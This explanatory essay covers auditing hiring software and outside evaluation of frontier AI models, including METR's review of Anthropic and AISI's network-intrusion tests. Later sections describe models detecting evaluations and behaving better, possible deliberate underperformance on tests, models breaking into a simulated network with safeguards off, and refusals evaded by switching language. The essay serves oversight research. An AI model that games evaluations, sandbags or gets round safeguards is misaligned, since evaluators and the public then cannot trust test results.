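Auditors often pay for each query, so they have a reason to choose queries carefully even when the vendor is honest. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, tested a method that fits two small models to the answers received so far, one with the largest fairness gap compatible with those answers and one with the smallest. The auditor then queries the cases where the two models disagree most, and stops when their gaps are close enough.

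The study measured how much better a system ranked one group's cases than another's. It used AUC, the probability that a system scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The table compares the method with stratified sampling, which draws cases at random from each group.

| Audited system | Target error in the AUC gap | Queries with the new method | Queries with stratified sampling | Saving |
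|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifier with deliberately added bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 | 41 times |
| Hate speech classifier with deliberately added bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 | 5.7 times |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 | 5.1 times |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 | 1.4 times |

The GPT-4.1-mini results are a better guide to auditing a commercial product, because the team built the bias into the other system. If a hiring product charged $1 per résumé, a fivefold saving would cut a $1,748 audit to $340. The 41-fold saving is also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for stratified sampling ran from 1,268 to 7,652 queries.

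The method also requires cases with known correct answers and enough computing power to refit the two models repeatedly. With GPT-4.1-mini, it was less accurate than ordinary sampling for roughly the first 100 queries. Hartmann and colleagues also warn that the result applies only to the system at one moment. The method does not detect whether a vendor alters its system's answers.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) addresses both altered answers and vendors' fear of revealing their models. The auditor submits one person from each group and learns only which of them gets the better decision, or that they tie. In a test with two groups and a linear model, this method had about half the error of Yan and Zhang's, although both errors were below 0.0001.

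An auditor can make the method more robust by asking about several similar groups of people and taking the most common answer. In one simulation where 40% of answers were falsified, the error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. But the guarantee holds only if the chance of falsifying any one answer stays below half, so a vendor that lied consistently could defeat it.

### Hiding the test

The simplest defense is not to announce the test. Regulators generally have to notify a company before an audit, according to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, but someone who buys an account does not. An unannounced test works only if the vendor can't identify the tester from the account name, the payment details or an unusual burst of résumés.

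An employer willing to help could mix test résumés with real ones. Adding 20 a week would produce 300 in 15 weeks without a noticeable jump in volume. The invented applicants would have to look real to the software, and the employer would have to remove them before they took an interview slot from a real applicant.

Godinot and colleagues' 2026 protocol uses cryptography to hide the test. The auditor and the vendor agree on a long list of cases. The vendor scores them all and commits to the answers. The auditor then looks up a random subset using private information retrieval, a technique for fetching entries from a database without its owner learning which ones. The vendor can't tailor its answers to the subset because it doesn't know which cases it contains.

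Without this protection, cheating takes little effort. In a sample of 400 people divided equally between two groups, a vendor can hide one percentage point of a gap by changing two answers. Suppose the auditor already knows five of the true answers from using the ordinary product, and the vendor has an 80% chance of failing to recognize each of these checks. The chance of catching the vendor is

1 − (1 − 0.8 × 2/400)⁵,

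or about 2%.

The team calculated what would happen if vendors tried to hide half of the gap between groups. For the racial gap in COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending, the protocol raised the number of answers the vendor had to change from 39 to 156. With 50 known answers, the auditor's chance of catching the vendor rose from 68% to 90%. In a hate speech dataset, where the smaller group made up only 8% of cases and the gap was tiny, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

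The vendor still knows the whole list and could treat everyone on it unusually well, so the known answers have to come from the product that ordinary customers use.

### Comparing the audit with real decisions

A vendor might give auditors a fair model through a special interface and give customers a different model. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows that an auditor who sees only the special interface can't detect this if the answers meet the fairness standard. A revised version of the paper cites differences that researchers found between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections.

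The team's solution is to check some answers against a second source that the vendor doesn't control. The two sources need not match perfectly. In a simulation based on income data, the auditor guessed people's sex from their first names and was right 94.2% of the time. Wrong guesses would cause some mismatches even with an honest company, so the auditor raised an alarm only when there were more mismatches than wrong guesses could explain.

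With 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, the reported chance of detecting the manipulation was 70%. This figure is rough, because the paper's own formula gives nearly 100% for the same inputs. The auditor has to measure the accuracy of the guesses independently, because a vendor could understate it and the auditor would then mistake manipulation for wrong guesses.

For hiring software, the second source could be a log of past decisions. An auditor could submit the same résumés to the audited version and compare the new scores with those that real applicants received. This assumes that the log is complete and unaltered and records the employer's settings. People who have obtained their own scores under data protection law could provide an independent check. If the software gives varying scores to identical résumés, as Talenteria's did, the auditor would need to compare many scores rather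 than expect each one to match.

Repeat audits can catch changes made after the first one if the vendor can't predict the audit dates. If a faulty version is live on half of all days, the chance that six checks on random days all miss it is about 1.6%. Auditors should repeat some old questions to find out whether the model has changed, and add new ones because a vendor could preserve the model's answers to the old questions and change everything else.

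### Proving which model produced a score

Cryptography could make some of these comparisons unnecessary. The vendor would publish a commitment, a digital fingerprint that ties it to one model without revealing the model. It would then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each score, so anyone could verify that the committed model had produced it. Godinot and colleagues note that such methods typically need the vendor's active cooperation and can require a lot of computing. Secure hardware can also verify which program ran, but auditors then have to trust its manufacturer.

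The proofs would have to accompany real applicants' scores, since a proof produced only during the audit wouldn't show what the vendor used afterward. They would also need to cover the software that reads the résumé and any filters applied to the score. Otherwise the vendor could change the result without changing the model.

The audited and deployed systems can behave differently even if they are proven to be identical. A program can respond differently to inputs that look like tests, as Volkswagen's emissions software did, and some frontier AI models recognize evaluations without being programmed to.

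## What carries over to outside evaluation of frontier AI models?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A hiring tool produces one kind of score, but a frontier model can write software, explain a diagnosis or break into a computer network. Outside evaluators mostly try to find out what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and whether its developer has adequate safeguards. Like auditors of hiring software, they depend on the company whose product they are examining for much of the evidence.

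### Who does the testing

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. It has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to models and tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organization founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years.

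The terms of outside evaluations vary by project. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then approved which non-public evidence METR could use publicly.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and its conditions for independence include that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can still require them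 to redact some sensitive findings.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build their successors, a company's technology could advance faster than outsiders can assess it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

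Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmark results into one score.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
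| Other reasonable ways to analyze it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, using all the evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Readers can examine the benchmark analysis but not most of the evidence behind the overall judgment. The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster.

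In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

The access nevertheless led to a criticism that an ordinary user could hardly have made. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa describes a private version of the same report, read by METR, in which the company called it plausible that the overall effect exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early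 warning threshold.

### A hacking test with the safeguards off

AISI's test of OpenAI's models had a more clear-cut outcome. Its researchers built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, and instructed models to break into it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

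| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If the 12 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is 74% to 100%. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that the model can do this. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence that it can't, because it might have succeeded with a different prompt or more time.

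The test conditions limit how far the result applies outside the laboratory. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. They are most relevant to cases where someone gets around the safeguards or steals the model.

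### What the agreement leaves out

The computer scientists who read pymetrics' code agreed not to test combinations of race and sex, and a later team with different data found adverse impact on Black women. The scope of a frontier evaluation similarly limits what it can show. METR studied Anthropic using records and interviews. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so the study is poor evidence about how those models behave. AISI ran a pre-release model, but its hacking test could not show how OpenAI supervises the model inside the company.

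A narrow scope can also leave a company's reasons for secrecy unexamined. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but METR did not review whether withholding that evidence was appropriate.

Neither case shows that the evaluators would have found something worse if they had been allowed to examine more. Readers need to know the scope of an evaluation so that they don't credit the company with passing tests that nobody ran.

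### Averages and attackers

Combining hundreds of jobs hid adverse impact in pymetrics' data, and averages can be just as misleading about what a model can do. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, an easier simulated attack with 32 steps. The model completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. AISI reports an average of 22 steps across all ten, so the other seven averaged about 18.

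An evaluator who sees only an average score can also miss what a model still can't do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but solved none at the elite level. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the labels don't quite match what is difficult for a model.

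The problem is worse for safeguards than for hiring, because people who want to misuse a model will look for its weak points, while job applicants can't choose which vendor's model an employer uses or how it is set up. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in English and 50% in another language, and an evaluator sends 980 requests in English and 20 in the other language. The overall refusal rate is 98%, but an attacker who uses the second language succeeds half the time.

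### Access that a company can take back

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges contends that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's evaluators because of such ties.

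METR's record is some evidence that its access has not made it timid. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic later expanded METR's access, and METR criticized the company's next report as well.

But this record can't show which questions METR avoided asking, or how Anthropic would respond to a finding that threatened a product launch. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. Pymetrics could also have cut off its researchers' access. It couldn't have taken away their right to publish, but that right is less useful if a company can redact the evidence.

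### When the result expires

Talenteria changed its scoring model after Privacy International's test, and frontier developers also update their models often. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three.

That increase by itself is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. More convincing evidence comes from Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten. The newer version beat it in three of ten attempts.

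AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, shortly before OpenAI launched it. Anyone applying the result to the public product has to assume that the two versions are similar, apart from the safeguards. A later update could also change what the model can do or how easily users can get around its restrictions.

Tests of frontier models can also become too easy. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and the OpenAI models beat it the first time AISI used it on them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run, so they now differ only in time and cost. A far more capable future model could also score 100%. Personality tests don't have this problem, because making Crystal better at judging people doesn't give everyone full marks.

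### Consistency before conclusions

A personality score that changes with the file format is a poor basis for rejecting anyone. METR's estimates also need to be checked for sensitivity to method. Brinsa notes that the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The choice of method therefore acts like a facet, as file format does for personality scores, and a reader who saw only the main estimate would be too confident in it.

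Informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff were even less reliable. Respondents estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR's May review had criticized an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The polls also have a validity problem, because even accurate answers about personal productivity would not show how fast the company's models were improving.

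Inconsistent performance should be interpreted differently when a test measures a dangerous ability. A typist who meets the required speed on only three days out of ten is unreliable, but a model that completes a cyberattack three times in ten is a serious threat because an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent and the defenders don't notice the failures, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Evaluators should therefore report both the success rate and the number of attempts.

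### Is an ordinary account enough?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators need more than the ability to send prompts and read answers. With access to a model's parameters and internal calculations, evaluators can search more efficiently for prompts that defeat its safeguards, retrain it to uncover hidden abilities, and study how it reaches an answer. Casper and colleagues also call for "outside-the-box" access to information such as training methods, data and the results of internal tests.

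Both recent evaluations support this argument. A subscriber could not have switched off GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards. A subscriber also sees only released models, which matters for estimates of how fast a company is advancing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could explain the trend at Anthropic as a single jump. Scores from unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look more likely.

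But more access doesn't guarantee a better evaluation. Like the team that read pymetrics' code, someone with a frontier model's parameters could know little about what happens when people use it. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors always disclose their access and methods so that readers can judge the findings.

Ordinary accounts still matter because thousands of people with different skills and languages can use them. The threat of suspension or legal action discourages some of them from testing, just as Proctorio's lawsuits may have discouraged critics of exam software. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues propose that developers promise not to suspend or sue people who do safety research in good faith. They consider companies' own researcher access programs an inadequate substitute, partly because the companies choose who takes part.

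Software companies have long had procedures for receiving reports of security holes. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that AI developers accept standardized reports of a wider range of flaws, and that there be a shared system for passing those reports on. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so telling only one developer may leave many users exposed. A flaw in one employer's hiring model is less likely to affect a competitor's product, unless both bought the same component.

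### Standards for an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders assess a whole company's safety and security practices, not just a single model. It sets out AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels range from limited audits over a fixed period to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. It also considers alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors.

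A stated level could have prevented some of the confusion over HireVue's press release by showing that the audit was a limited review.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks the emphasis on auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Publication would also help readers tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one.

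New York's hiring law supports her concern, since it led some companies to treat a required ratio as proof of fairness. But waiting for a mature science also has a drawback, because companies are releasing powerful models in the meantime. The two approaches are partly compatible. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised or secured its computers, even if nobody yet knows how to measure the chance that a model will escape human control.

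### Security, cost and a shortage of people

Developers can reasonably worry that evaluators will leak their secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

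These incidents are a reason to control how evaluators work rather than to exclude them. Evaluators who use a company's equipment in its offices, as the METR team does at Anthropic, have less need to copy sensitive files to their own systems. But the company may be able to see what they are looking at, which makes it harder to run a test without warning.

Running a test can be cheap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, twelve attempts would total about $2,000, less than New York University's researchers paid for their software accounts. Skilled work is the larger expense. For example, AISI spent five months preparing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps.

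METR's study of Anthropic took about half a person-year. If METR did the same work continuously at the five companies it has worked with, it would need 12 or 13 people for that one question. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. If governments require more audits than qualified people can carry out, companies might turn to auditors who can complete the paperwork but not find the problems, which seems to have happened in New York.

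### Where hiring software is a poor guide

Anyone with an account can query many frontier models, while an outsider often can't obtain a hiring product at all. Outside testers can therefore find many faults in frontier models without permission. They are in a worse position when the risk comes from a model the company uses only internally, because they may not even know it exists.

Hiring software also produces decisions about identifiable people. A rejected applicant can request data, complain to a regulator or sue, and pooled results can show whether the software disadvantages a group. A potential victim of a future cyberattack has no personal score to request. For the most serious risks, evaluators also can't wait to check predictions against outcomes, the way a lender can wait to see who repays.

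Publishing an impact ratio may embarrass a vendor, but it doesn't help anyone do harm. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals, so withholding parts of it is sometimes right. Anthropic's redactions are harder to judge. Details that would help competitors build more powerful models faster could increase the danger to the public, but they are also commercially valuable, and an outsider who can't see them can't tell which concern led Anthropic to redact them. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. Elected representatives would then see the evidence without making it public, though few of them have the expertise to evaluate it.

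Another difference is that a hiring vendor has to intervene to treat an auditor's résumés differently, whereas a frontier model can detect by itself that a scenario looks artificial and behave better as a result, even if its developer is honest. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the company's safety tests, reports more signs that the model had detected it was being evaluated.

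The possibility that a model recognizes a test weakens some findings much more than others. Knowing that Zero Energy was a test would not have enabled GPT-6.2 Astra to break into it, so the successes still count. A failure is more ambiguous, because a model could deliberately perform badly. Good behavior is the most doubtful result, because a model that follows instructions during a test may act differently when it believes the consequences are real. Evaluators can make their scenarios more realistic, examine records of the model's ordinary work, or, with access to its internal calculations, look for signs that it has recognized a test. Each of these requires more help from the developer.

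### What the rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, commit to having qualified independent evaluators test those models in addition to doing their own tests. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. A shortage of evaluators can also exempt a developer, provided it searched early for qualified ones and could not find any.

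The code also covers research after a model's release. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as respecting users' confidential data. A developer normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. These terms are close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but people who test hiring software have no comparable protection.

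The United States relies mainly on voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September 2026 agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company that broke this pledge would risk damage to its reputation but would probably not be fined.

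Congress has considered making audits compulsory. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, a 269-page proposal released on June 4, would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. It would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected the proposal within hours.

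In July, members of both parties introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). OpenAI supports outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But as of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer, including one with outside-audit requirements, had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).
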